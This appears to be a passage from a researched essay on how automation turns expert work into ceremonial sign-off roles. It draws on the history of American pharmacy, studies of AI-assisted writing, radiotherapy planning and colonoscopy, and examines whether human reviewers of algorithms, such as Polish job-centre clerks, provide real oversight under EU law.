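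Savage would probably disagree that the pharmacist's role was ceremonial by then. She argues that the core of pharmacy had always been to guarantee the strength and purity of drugs, and that compounding was only one of the tasks around it. On her account, pharmacists still did this core task by storing drugs properly, checking prescriptions for errors and keeping records.

But her own history suggests that manufacturers had taken over much of this guarantee. In 1937 about 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that its manufacturer had made with a poisonous solvent. A pharmacist with a sealed bottle could hardly have known this, although pharmacies' records did help with the recall. Checking prescriptions was a real safeguard, but Buerki and Vottero report that most pharmacists in the 1930s felt uncomfortable discussing drug therapy with the doctors who prescribed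 it. The pharmacist's role was probably close to ceremonial in choosing treatments, but less so in catching errors.

### The "incomplete" profession

Pharmacists' standing was shaky even before factories took over making medicines. The US War Department declined to routinely make pharmacists officers in either world war. In the second, it cited their low professional status, while commissioning nurses with less education.

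The sociologists Norman Denzin and Curtis Mettlin made the best-known case against pharmacy's status as a profession in *Incomplete Professionalization* (1968). They argued that pharmacy had acquired some features of a profession, such as schools and a licence, but not others. Pharmacists advertised, which professions normally discourage, and put business interests ahead of service. Above all, pharmacy had failed to gain control over drugs, the focus of its work. By then manufacturers made them and doctors decided who should take them. Harvey Whitney's *1976 Award Recipient* reports that other social scientists called pharmacy "marginal", "peripheral" or a "quasiprofession".

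Such a low opinion of the profession was insulting, and it could also threaten pharmacy's legal powers. Meriwether concluded that pharmacy wasn't a profession in the fullest sense and therefore shouldn't regulate itself. He thought the best alternative was probably a board made up mostly of non-pharmacists, with an emphasis on giving advice.

Later sociologists objected to the label. Dingwall and Wilson (1995) replied directly to the thesis in *Is pharmacy really an 'incomplete profession'?*. Hibbert, Bissell and Ward, in *Consumerism and professional work in the community pharmacy*, summarise the newer view that pharmacists turn a drug, which is just a substance, into a medicine, which has meaning and purpose for the person taking it. This view fairly describes a good conversation at the counter, but it fits American pharmacy of the 1950s less well because the code ruled out most of that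 conversation.

### From the drug to the patient

The recovery began with people who thought pharmacists should be responsible for how patients used drugs. In 1960 Eugene White, a pharmacist in a small Virginia town, removed the commercial fixtures from his drugstore, relied entirely on prescriptions and kept a record card for each patient. Few shops could afford to copy him. Hospitals were a better place to start because their pharmacists worked near doctors and had no cosmetics or cigars to sell.

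Hospital pharmacists developed clinical pharmacy, in which the pharmacist helps to choose a patient's drugs and watches for harmful effects. Donald Brodie gave the movement its aim in 1965, when he said that the ultimate goal of pharmacy must be the safe use of drugs by the public. Safe use had become harder because new drugs were more powerful than the old mixtures, left less room for error and could interact with each other. Pharmacies that had installed computers to bill insurers could also use them to search for dangerous combinations.

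APhA dropped the ban on discussing prescriptions from its code in 1969. The current version, the *Code of Ethics for Pharmacists*, begins with the relationship between pharmacist and patient.

Charles Hepler and Linda Strand went further in *Opportunities and Responsibilities in Pharmaceutical Care*, a 1989 conference paper that became widely read in 1990. They started from how much illness and death medicines cause, and defined pharmaceutical care as providing drug therapy to achieve "definite outcomes" that improve a patient's quality of life. The pharmacist would work with the patient and other professionals to design a treatment plan, carry it out and monitor the results.

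In a case from Buerki and Vottero's textbook, a woman's doctor told her that her high blood pressure was under control, so she stopped taking her tablets and soon had a crippling stroke. Her pharmacist hadn't noticed that she had stopped. If a pharmacist's only duty is to supply the right tablets, hers did nothing wrong, but a pharmacist who is responsible for the outcome should have asked why she was no longer collecting them.

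In 1990 Congress required pharmacists to offer advice to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Pharmacists also began giving more vaccinations that decade, and Express Scripts' *The history of pharmacy* notes that pharmacies became important vaccination sites during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The right to prescribe is the biggest change in pharmacists' formal authority. British pharmacists have been able to qualify as independent prescribers since 2006, but at first they needed a separate course after registration. Those who complete the reformed training from 2026 can prescribe as soon as they register. Pharmacists once had to send patients' questions back to the doctor, and can now make some of the doctor's decisions.

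Pharmacists who have the right to prescribe may still prescribe little, since in a busy shop they also need time, access to patients' records and someone willing to pay for the consultation. Letting them prescribe also revives an old worry about whether a person who profits from selling medicines should choose them. Pharmacists who can't prescribe still depend on doctors to act on their advice. *Formal leadership perceptions about the autonomy of Pharmacy* points out that people still use the number of suggestions doctors accept as an indicator of pharmacists' work.

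### What patients and pharmacists got out of it

Trials support some of pharmacists' new work. The Cochrane review *Pharmacist Services for Non-Hospitalised Patients* (de Barra et al., 2018) examined 116 trials and found that these services may help more patients reach their blood pressure target, but make little or no difference to hospital admissions or deaths. Many of the trials were too small or too short to detect a modest effect on deaths.

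Victor and colleagues (2018), in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops*, studied 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were regular customers at 52 Los Angeles barbershops. In some shops, pharmacists met the men and prescribed drugs under an agreement with the men's doctors. In the others, barbers encouraged the men to see a doctor and live more healthily. After six months, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by 27 points in the first group and 9 in the second. The pharmacists' decisions clearly affected the patients' outcomes, though part of the benefit presumably came from the convenience of being treated at the barbershop.

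More attention from a pharmacist doesn't always help patients, so a profession's new task needs testing as much as a new drug does. *Does Home Based Medication Review Keep Older People Out of Hospital?* (Holland and colleagues, 2005) describes a study in which pharmacists visited patients over 80 who had recently been in hospital. In the next six months, the visited patients had 234 emergency admissions and the others had 178. The visits may have made patients quicker to seek help, or the extra medicines they took as a result may have had side effects.

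Retail pharmacists have gained less satisfaction from the new role than its advocates hoped. In the 2019 National Pharmacist Workforce Study, 71% of full-time American pharmacists rated their workload as high or excessively high, up from 66% in 2014. In 2023 some pharmacists at CVS and Walgreens walked out over staffing, complaining that they had to give vaccinations on top of filling prescriptions. A heavy workload does not mean that a job lacks purpose. Some of these pharmacists might have enjoyed the clinical work if they had had time for it, but their employers added it to the counting and labelling instead of replacing those tasks.

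Recognition has also lagged. About 60% of American pharmacists work for chain, department or grocery stores, and *Pharmacy Practice in High-Volume Community Settings* reports that other health professionals still often overlook their clinical work. *Public Perception of the Range of Roles Played by Professional Pharmacists* found that Poles tend to see pharmacists as people who sell and hand out medicines, and aren't interested in consulting them about their health. The profession has recovered much more fully in hospitals than in retail pharmacies.

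### Why pharmacy could recover, and what AI changes

The licence kept the profession going while it had little else to sustain it. Pharmacies needed a pharmacist to dispense, so schools kept training them, and there were still pharmacists to take up clinical work. Savage doubts that licensing makes a profession, and credits university pharmacists, who devised a new strategy around a doctoral degree and persuaded the rest. Both explanations could be right, since the professors would have had few people to persuade if pharmacies had been able to operate without pharmacists. But a licence doesn't protect professionals from their employers. After three Nordic countries changed their rules on who could own pharmacies, new commercial owners easily blocked attempts to raise professional standards, according to *Social Pharmacy and Clinical Pharmacy*.

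Most other experts facing AI have less legal protection than pharmacists. Radiologists and other doctors are the main exceptions, as long as the law and insurers keep requiring them.

Pharmacists also found a job that needed doing. Patients were taking more and stronger drugs, and doctors couldn't keep track of all the ways these might go wrong. AI may well create similar needs. For example, patients may need help when several programs give them conflicting advice. But such needs can support a profession only if software can't meet them more cheaply.

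The change was also slow. Compounding took about 40 years to fall from three-quarters of prescriptions to almost none, and clinical pharmacy took decades more to spread. The new role came too late for many of the pharmacists who lost the craft, and mainly benefited the next generation. A pharmacist who was 25 in 1935 was 55 when Brodie described the new goal and nearly 80 when Hepler and Strand proposed pharmaceutical care. At Anthropic, Claude took over most of the coding in about 15 months, which leaves engineers much less time to develop another speciality, let alone train people for it.

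The most important difference may be that tablet presses could only make tablets, while AI can already do some of the work that pharmacists moved into. A press couldn't ask a patient about side effects or notice that she had stopped taking her medicine. The software that renews prescriptions in Utah makes a decision much like the one American pharmacists lost the authority to make in 1952. AI can also answer patients' questions about their drugs at any hour. Vaccination is less exposed to automation for now because someone has to give the injection, but it uses only a small part of a pharmacist's training.

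## What the loss does to purpose and standing

In the 1950s American pharmacists had secure jobs and an almost exclusive right to dispense prescription drugs, but little say over treatment. Experts in such a position can lose autonomy, other people's esteem, the chance to achieve something difficult, or any way for themselves or others to tell what difference they made. These losses don't always occur together.

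| Loss | Who has clearly suffered it | Who has mostly escaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Translators whose agencies insist on post-editing | Go professionals, who choose every move they play |
| Visible contribution | Software engineers who approve code that agents wrote | Pharmacists who treat patients face to face |
| Esteem | Mid-century American pharmacists, whom sociologists called marginal | Shin Jin-seo, whose fans sponsored his match against a machine |
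| Achievement | Mathematicians whose papers rest on an AI's proofs | Engineers who finish projects they could never have attempted alone |

A remedy for one loss may therefore do nothing for another. More autonomy wouldn't have helped Lee Sedol, for example.

### Approving work instead of doing it

A person who can only accept or reject a proposal can stop a bad result but can't shape a good one. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) tested how people react to this. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone and, on a second day, another with ChatGPT under one of three sets of rules. One group could only confirm or reject what ChatGPT produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Another group came up with the idea and outline, then left the drafting and editing to ChatGPT. The third group worked with ChatGPT throughout.

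The students who only confirmed or rejected were the least satisfied, and they finished no sooner than the others. From the first day to the second, their stories' quality ratings fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale relative to those of the students who worked with ChatGPT throughout (p = 0.007). Students who had written well alone did worse under the confirm-or-reject rules than under the other two sets of rules.

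The students who chose the idea and outline avoided the clearest losses of satisfaction and quality, even though ChatGPT wrote the text. In Derber's terms, they roughly kept control over ends and gave up much of their control over means. Keeping control over ends seems to have consoled them. Translators who post-edit get much less of this consolation, because they start work after software has made the first decisions.

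The confirming group had something close to a ceremonial role, but only for one session, and they had not built careers on writing stories. They also used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model. Many experts will have to approve work that is better than their own, which might make the role easier to accept or more painful.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying 42 people at five sites of a North American hospital system where new software drafted radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Most were doctors, medical physicists or dosimetrists (the specialists who design the plans), and eight were administrators. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans improved slightly. But a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," and a dosimetrist who used to work out three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two.

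Early on, staff described the software as a "teammate". Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters", "button-pushers" or "rubber stampers". They worried more about being left with jobs that meant little than about losing them. They still had real authority at the time, and one senior doctor ignored the software's plan in a difficult case with unusual anatomy. The study had no comparison group, and many of the specialists had distrusted AI from the start, so it can't establish how common such fears are among experts.

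Wu and colleagues (2025) found in four experiments with more than 3,500 people that motivation at work depends on more than autonomy. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different one alone. Fortune (2025) reports that their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, fell by 11%, while their boredom rose by 20%. On a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would lower a score of 5 to about 4.5.

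Wu and colleagues' summary, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *Research*, explains that people felt less in control when they used ChatGPT and regained that feeling when they worked alone. They also became more bored when they worked alone. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had taken over the most demanding part of the first task, which is often the most interesting part, and that solo work felt dull by contrast. An expert who alternates between approving and doing might find both less rewarding. But these tasks were short, and most people could do them without years of training.

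### Contributions that nobody can see

When a person and a program produce something together, the result doesn't show who did what. A radiologist who checks an AI's draft thoroughly and finds it correct submits the same report as one who just signs it. The careful radiologist gets no credit for checking and may start to wonder whether checking is worthwhile.

Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment also shows how differences in skill can disappear from the finished work. On the first day, students who scored higher on a test of verbal creativity wrote better stories. On the second day, when they had ChatGPT's help, the scores no longer predicted quality. The first-day link was weak. A typical difference in scores went with a difference of about a tenth of a point in story quality, which a reader would hardly have noticed. The same levelling would matter more in a profession where the best members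 are far better than the rest and owe their reputation to that gap.

In a 2026 study of Dutch and American participants by Nikolova and colleagues, believing that a machine had done the creative part of a task also made the task feel less meaningful and reduced the effort people put into it. Brookings notes that even small effects could add up for workers who often see AI's output, and advises employers to make individual contributions visible.

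Ehsan and colleagues tried something similar in the cancer study by adding a display to the planning software that showed who had changed earlier plans, and why. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues correct the AI and found it reassuring to be "still needed". Another staff member used the records as evidence when management questioned whether each shift needed two physicists.

Such records help only experts who change outcomes. In a truly ceremonial role, they would show how rarely the expert makes a difference. Meyer and Rowan would expect both the organisation and the expert to prefer not to keep the records.

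### Esteem and being the person others ask

Colleagues and clients respect experts partly because they need their help. If software can apply what an expert knows, they may stop asking the expert. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals expect this.

The researchers recruited 61 people who worked in human resources, marketing, sales or management, and gave each a realistic problem from their field. The salespeople, for example, dealt with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they could approve. Software then turned each participant's decisions and reasoning into reusable instructions. The researchers asked half the participants whether AI systems could use these instructions, and the other half whether human professionals could.

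| Response | AI would use the expertise | People would use the expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to share | 76.7% | 96.8% |
| Expected to lose influence (1–7) | 4.07 | 3.10 |
| Expected to lose control over how it was interpreted (1–7) | 4.70 | 3.94 |
| Would be more willing to share if credited (1–7) | 6.07 | 4.97 |

Participants expected to lose more influence if AI used their expertise, but their rating of 4.07 is close to the middle of the scale, so on average they had no strong expectation either way. The researchers also compared the groups on six possible consequences, so this difference (p = 0.020) could be due to chance. The evidence on credit is much stronger (p < 0.001). It suggests that many people would give their knowledge to a machine more readily if others still knew whose it was, although some participants preferred to stay anonymous.

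Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Professional Input* that experts may also give their knowledge away without deciding to. Experts teach software by giving it examples, correcting its output and explaining choices they used to make by intuition. If someone trains the software on these corrections, it becomes more useful and the experts may become less so. The paper does not measure how much expertise the software gains this way.

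Researchers know much less about what outsiders think of these experts. One physicist in the cancer study worried that managers would come to see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI", but managers took no steps in that direction during the study. The mock jurors in the radiology experiment were outsiders, but they were judging one radiologist accused of a mistake rather than radiologists in general.

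### Gaps in achievement

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps", situations where people can no longer achieve things through their work as they once could. They assess an achievement by the value of the result, how much the person's own actions contributed to it, how much effort or commitment it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They think automation can weaken the first three.

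A radiologist who signs an AI's correct report contributes to something valuable, since the report may save a patient's life. But the radiologist did little to produce the report and put little effort into it. Signing it is hardly an achievement on Danaher and Nyholm's account, however much the patient benefits.

That account seems too harsh on a careful reviewer. A lifeguard who rescues nobody all summer has still done something worthwhile by watching the water. A reviewer who reads every draft closely and almost never finds a mistake is in much the same position, because they made an effort and would have stepped in if necessary. Still, it may be hard to feel proud of such work when nothing ever seems to happen.

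Some replies to Danaher and Nyholm make little difference to the experts themselves. For example, Tigard denied that achievement gaps are a kind of "responsibility gap", the term philosophers use when a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. But he agreed that automation could take away people's opportunities to achieve something at work.

Scripter's (2024) more important objection, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, is that automation can remove some achievements from working life without leaving fewer overall. To show that people are worse off on balance, Danaher and Nyholm would also have to show that automation destroys more opportunities for achievement than it creates. Scripter argues that automation can also spread achievement or replace one kind with another.

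Pharmacy replaced compounding with clinical work, but the new work mostly benefited a later generation of pharmacists. Even if the total number of opportunities stays the same, that may be little comfort to the people who lost theirs.

Scripter also thinks "autonomy gap" is a better name for the problem when workers become subservient to AI. The name fits a translator whose agency insists on post-editing, but not the mathematician who wrote papers based on AI-discovered proofs and wasn't proud of them. As far as anyone knows, that mathematician chose to write them, so the problem was a lack of achievement.

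Knell and Rüther, whom Scripter cites, go further than Danaher and Nyholm, arguing that full automation of work would also take away the point of trying, because people could no longer rationally aim to produce valuable results through their jobs. Correspondence chess players keep trying even though engines find nearly all the same moves, but they play for the sake of the game. A doctor who kept making diagnoses for their own sake after software had settled them would be wasting the patient's time.

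### What a ceremonial post still provides

Even a job without achievement may be much better than no job. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda reached a similar view through her research on unemployment. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books. Jahoda later argued that employment provides five things besides income: structure for the day, regular activity, contact with people outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, and status and identity.

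A full-time ceremonial post still provides the first two. Social contact is less certain, because colleagues who turn to AI for help have less reason to talk to each other. A hospital still exists to treat the sick, but a doctor whose signature changes nothing may feel that she has no part in that work.

Identity may be the most fragile of the five. The law lets experts keep their titles, but they may stop believing those titles mean anything. One participant in the cancer study didn't want to be "just there to sign off" and asked, "What's the point of calling me a specialist?" Experts could lose their professional identity in their own eyes years before other people notice any change.

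Jahoda's account is a good reason to expect that most people would be better off in a ceremonial post than unemployed. It can't show how much worse such a post is than the job it replaced, because she compared people who had work with people who had none. To learn whether ceremonial posts are worth preserving for their holders' sake, researchers would need to compare these experts with former colleagues who lost their jobs or moved to other work.

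### Why some workers become more satisfied

Many workers like using AI. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence usage on employees’ innovative job performance* linked using generative AI to higher job satisfaction, because it helped employees acquire and share knowledge. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* linked working with AI to greater engagement, partly because people found their work more meaningful and became more confident in their creativity.

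AI can also help and harm the same people. In *Dual pathways of generative AI use*, a survey of 541 employees, those who used AI more were less sure what their role was, but more confident that they could take on a wider range of tasks. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, which surveyed employees twice, linked AI use to intrinsic motivation, which was in turn linked to later burnout.

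These results probably conflict partly because "using AI" covers very different jobs. One employee asks AI for ideas and decides what to do with them, while another approves work that AI has finished. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* suggests that people find work with AI more satisfying and meaningful when they take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome. But accountability probably doesn't help without control, since the Danish software engineers were anxious about answering for code they couldn't fully vouch for. A ceremonial role combines full accountability with almost no control, so it may be worse than either doing the work or handing it over completely.

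This research includes few large field studies of experts. A much-cited 2024 paper seemed to be one, but its findings are not reliable. It reported that materials scientists became less satisfied with their work after an AI tool took over much of the job of generating ideas. In 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper and said it had no confidence in the data.

Most of the remaining studies are short, use volunteers, and rely on people's ratings of their own feelings. Such ratings are a reasonable way to measure purpose, which is partly a belief about one's own work. But a study of students who spend an afternoon approving stories can't show how ten years of similar work would affect a doctor. Surveys also can't easily separate cause from effect. People who already enjoy their jobs may be more eager to try AI, which would make AI look like the cause of their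 enjoyment.

### How experts cope

In 2001 Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton introduced the term "job crafting" for the ways workers reshape their own jobs by changing their tasks, their relationships at work or how they think about what they do. Some of the cancer specialists did this to keep their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the software. A physicist ran a weekly bet on what the software would propose, with a free coffee for whoever came closest. A doctor recorded a weekly session of manual work as "quality assurance for AI validation", presumably because this was easier to justify to management.

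Only a minority did such things, and job crafting requires some freedom. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 review, suggests that workers with discretion over AI may reorganise their tasks to make them more meaningful, while those in rigid workflows may just comply. An insurer's doctor who signs refusals in batches of 50 has almost nothing to reshape. The people in the most ceremonial roles may therefore be the least able to improve them.

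Experts can also move closer to the people they serve, as pharmacists did in hospitals and as translators do when they find their own clients. This can restore esteem, because clients who deal with an expert directly can see what she contributes. It won't work for everyone. Many radiologists seldom meet the patients whose scans they read, and a client who only wants a cheap, accurate result has no reason to pay for a conversation.

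Professions can respond as a group by restricting who may do the work or use the title. This can protect jobs and pay, but it doesn't give members anything more to decide. Participants in the cancer study proposed a list of decisions that hospitals should never automate. Such a list would protect the use of judgement as well as the job, provided that patients didn't get worse treatment as a result.

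Individuals can try to guard their knowledge too. Song and colleagues asked 30 people about sharing their knowledge with AI, and seven refused. But if three experts know the same thing and each independently has a 7-in-30 chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is about 1%. Withholding knowledge is therefore unlikely to protect experts unless they act together or know something that nobody else does.

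Some experts leave, as Lee did. This is hard in mid-career, because much of a professional's training may be of little use in another job. Departures also distort the research, because surveys of people still in an occupation miss those who left because they found the change unbearable. Suppose 100 translators rate their satisfaction out of five, and 20 of them average 2 while the other 80 average 3.5. If the unhappy 20 leave, average satisfaction rises from 3.2 to 3.5, although nobody who stayed is any happier.

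## Whether a nominal human role still provides oversight

Experts who dislike approving a machine's work may still protect the public by doing it. That depends on how many of the machine's errors they catch and how many of its correct answers they wrongly change. Employers rarely publish either number, but some arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be to improve on the machine's work.

### When review does more harm than good

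Suppose software decides N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of the errors, but also wrongly overrides a share w of the correct outputs. On balance, the reviewer prevents this many errors:

N × (ec − (1 − e)w)

The table uses illustrative figures. It assumes 10,000 cases and a reviewer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Errors created | Net effect | Highest w at which the reviewer breaks even |
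|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 98 | 38 more errors | about 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 15 | about 100 | about 85 more errors | about 0.15% |

Even a reviewer who wrongly overrides only one correct output in a hundred does more harm than good, because there are so many correct outputs to spoil. The last column, ec ÷ (1 − e), gives the share of correct outputs the reviewer can spoil before the harm outweighs the benefit. That limit is one in 163 at a 2% error rate and one in 663 at 0.5%. A reviewer who was useful when the software arrived can therefore become harmful as the software improves, without getting any worse at the job.

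The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so by that measure a reviewer helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. But one kind is often much worse. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the reviewer in the first row can wrongly override up to 6% of correct outputs and still do more good than harm. Cancer screening might have a ratio like this, because a missed tumour can kill and a wrong override may only mean another scan.

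### Why reviewers miss errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one in a hundred did. Better software makes errors rarer, so it may make the remaining ones harder to catch.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. People defer too much to the algorithm, a tendency known as automation bias, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse. A reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones will make both mistakes.

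Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch AI's mistakes. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still has to notice what it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors who use AI get worse at working without it.

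In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop (p = 0.0089), but the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a different mix of patients, the season or another change at the centres could explain part of the drop.

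*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no clear loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
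|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the results after they stopped using AI are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish researchers estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though not against a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian doctors judged polyp size by eye and not every polyp is an adenoma.

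Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured how they did without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors go back to working alone. That would reassure a hospital whose software breaks down for a month, but less so a hospital that relies on reviewers to notice the mistakes of software they use every day.

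### Clerks who could change the computer's answer

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. It scored 24 answers, eight from existing records and 16 entered by a clerk during an interview. The second group could apply for the widest range of help, while the third group, which included about a third of the unemployed, could get almost none. Clerks had the right to change a person's group. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites a ministry figure showing that clerks did this in only 0.58% of cases. At that rate, a clerk with the average caseload of 234 people would have changed the group for one or two of them.

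Clerks had to type a justification to change the group the software chose, but could accept its choice without explanation. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the clerk's questions. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how well clerks could oversee it. Automation bias may be part of why clerks agreed with the software, but a clerk without that bias would still have had good reasons to agree.

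Yet the 0.58% doesn't measure all of the clerks' influence, because they also decided how to ask the questions and which listed answer came closest to what a person had said. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one clerk sometimes ticked "too much competition" instead. Some staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the third group whatever their score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the share of corrected cases below 4% and also note that clerks sometimes chose their inputs to influence the result. Hardly anyone could check the clerks' judgement. The unemployed couldn't see what the clerk had ticked and had no right of appeal.

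It isn't even clear what a correct answer would have been. By law, the help had to suit each person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the other two, and later quietly changed these targets to 70% and 15%. Nobody had estimated people's chances of finding work. A clerk who checked one case at a time, however carefully, couldn't have discovered how the ministry had set the formula.

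People outside the job centres brought the system to an end. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the scoring rules after a court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes how campaigners then persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to refer the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds, because a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament specified which personal data it used. The government withdrew the system the following year. According to an official evaluation that GISWatch cites, 44% of job-centre staff considered the tool useless for their everyday work, although staff had hardly ever overruled it.

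### Who takes the blame, and who hears the complaint

A person who can't do much to prevent errors may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

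One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the control room's designers, managers who had ignored a recurring fault, and lax regulators also shaped what happened.

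In the formula, shutting off the pumps counts as a wrong override, and it shows how much harm a single one can do. The operators had worse information than the automatic system they overruled. An expert who sees only the software's summary of a case may be in a similar position. Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often people in such roles get unfair blame.

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight create "a false sense of security" and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after a democratic review approved its case.

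Poland's formula might not have passed such a review, since the ministry would have had to defend its 60% target in public. But reviews could also delay useful software, and a review body with too many applications might start approving them without reading them. Not all oversight rules fail. In Medicare's trial in Texas, physicians apparently reversed more than half of the initial refusals.

Someone could accept everything Green says about accuracy and still want a human involved, because even a reviewer who never improves a decision might explain it, listen to an objection and answer for the result. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the AI, when the central question is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. That person may also know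 something relevant that nobody recorded.

A signature alone provides none of these benefits. The Polish clerks could hardly explain a score that came from a hidden formula, and the people they scored couldn't appeal. Making reviewers answer for results they can't influence puts them in Elish's crumple zone. The argument is a much better case for employing someone to hear complaints who has the information and power to change the outcome. That person wouldn't need to sign the thousands of decisions that nobody disputes.

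### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under official guidance quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation can't avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

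In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts but leaves lending decisions to banks (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023). The court observed that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the bank draws strongly on it. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains that treating the score as only a preparatory step would have left a gap in people's protection. The court left it to a German court to examine whether German law provided a valid basis for the scoring.

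In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ruling gives real authority more weight than formal authority. Its logic may extend to clerks or doctors who nearly always accept what software recommends. Where Article 22 applies, an organisation can have a person really make the decision, or it can automate the decision openly under one of the article's exceptions, usually giving people the right to human intervention and to contest the result. A ceremonial sign-off leaves the decision to the software without openly automating it.

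Courts will still find it hard to identify one, because a low override rate alone doesn't show whether bank staff looked at the applications.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

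Lawmakers postponed these requirements in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors reviewers must catch, or a maximum share of correct outputs they may wrongly change. A company might therefore provide a stop button and a training course and still have reviewers who make decisions worse. The United States could have the same problem. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes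 a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some experimental evidence supports asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the software's. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked those designs less. But judging first takes extra time, and the chest X-ray experiment showed that it doesn't guarantee a better final answer.

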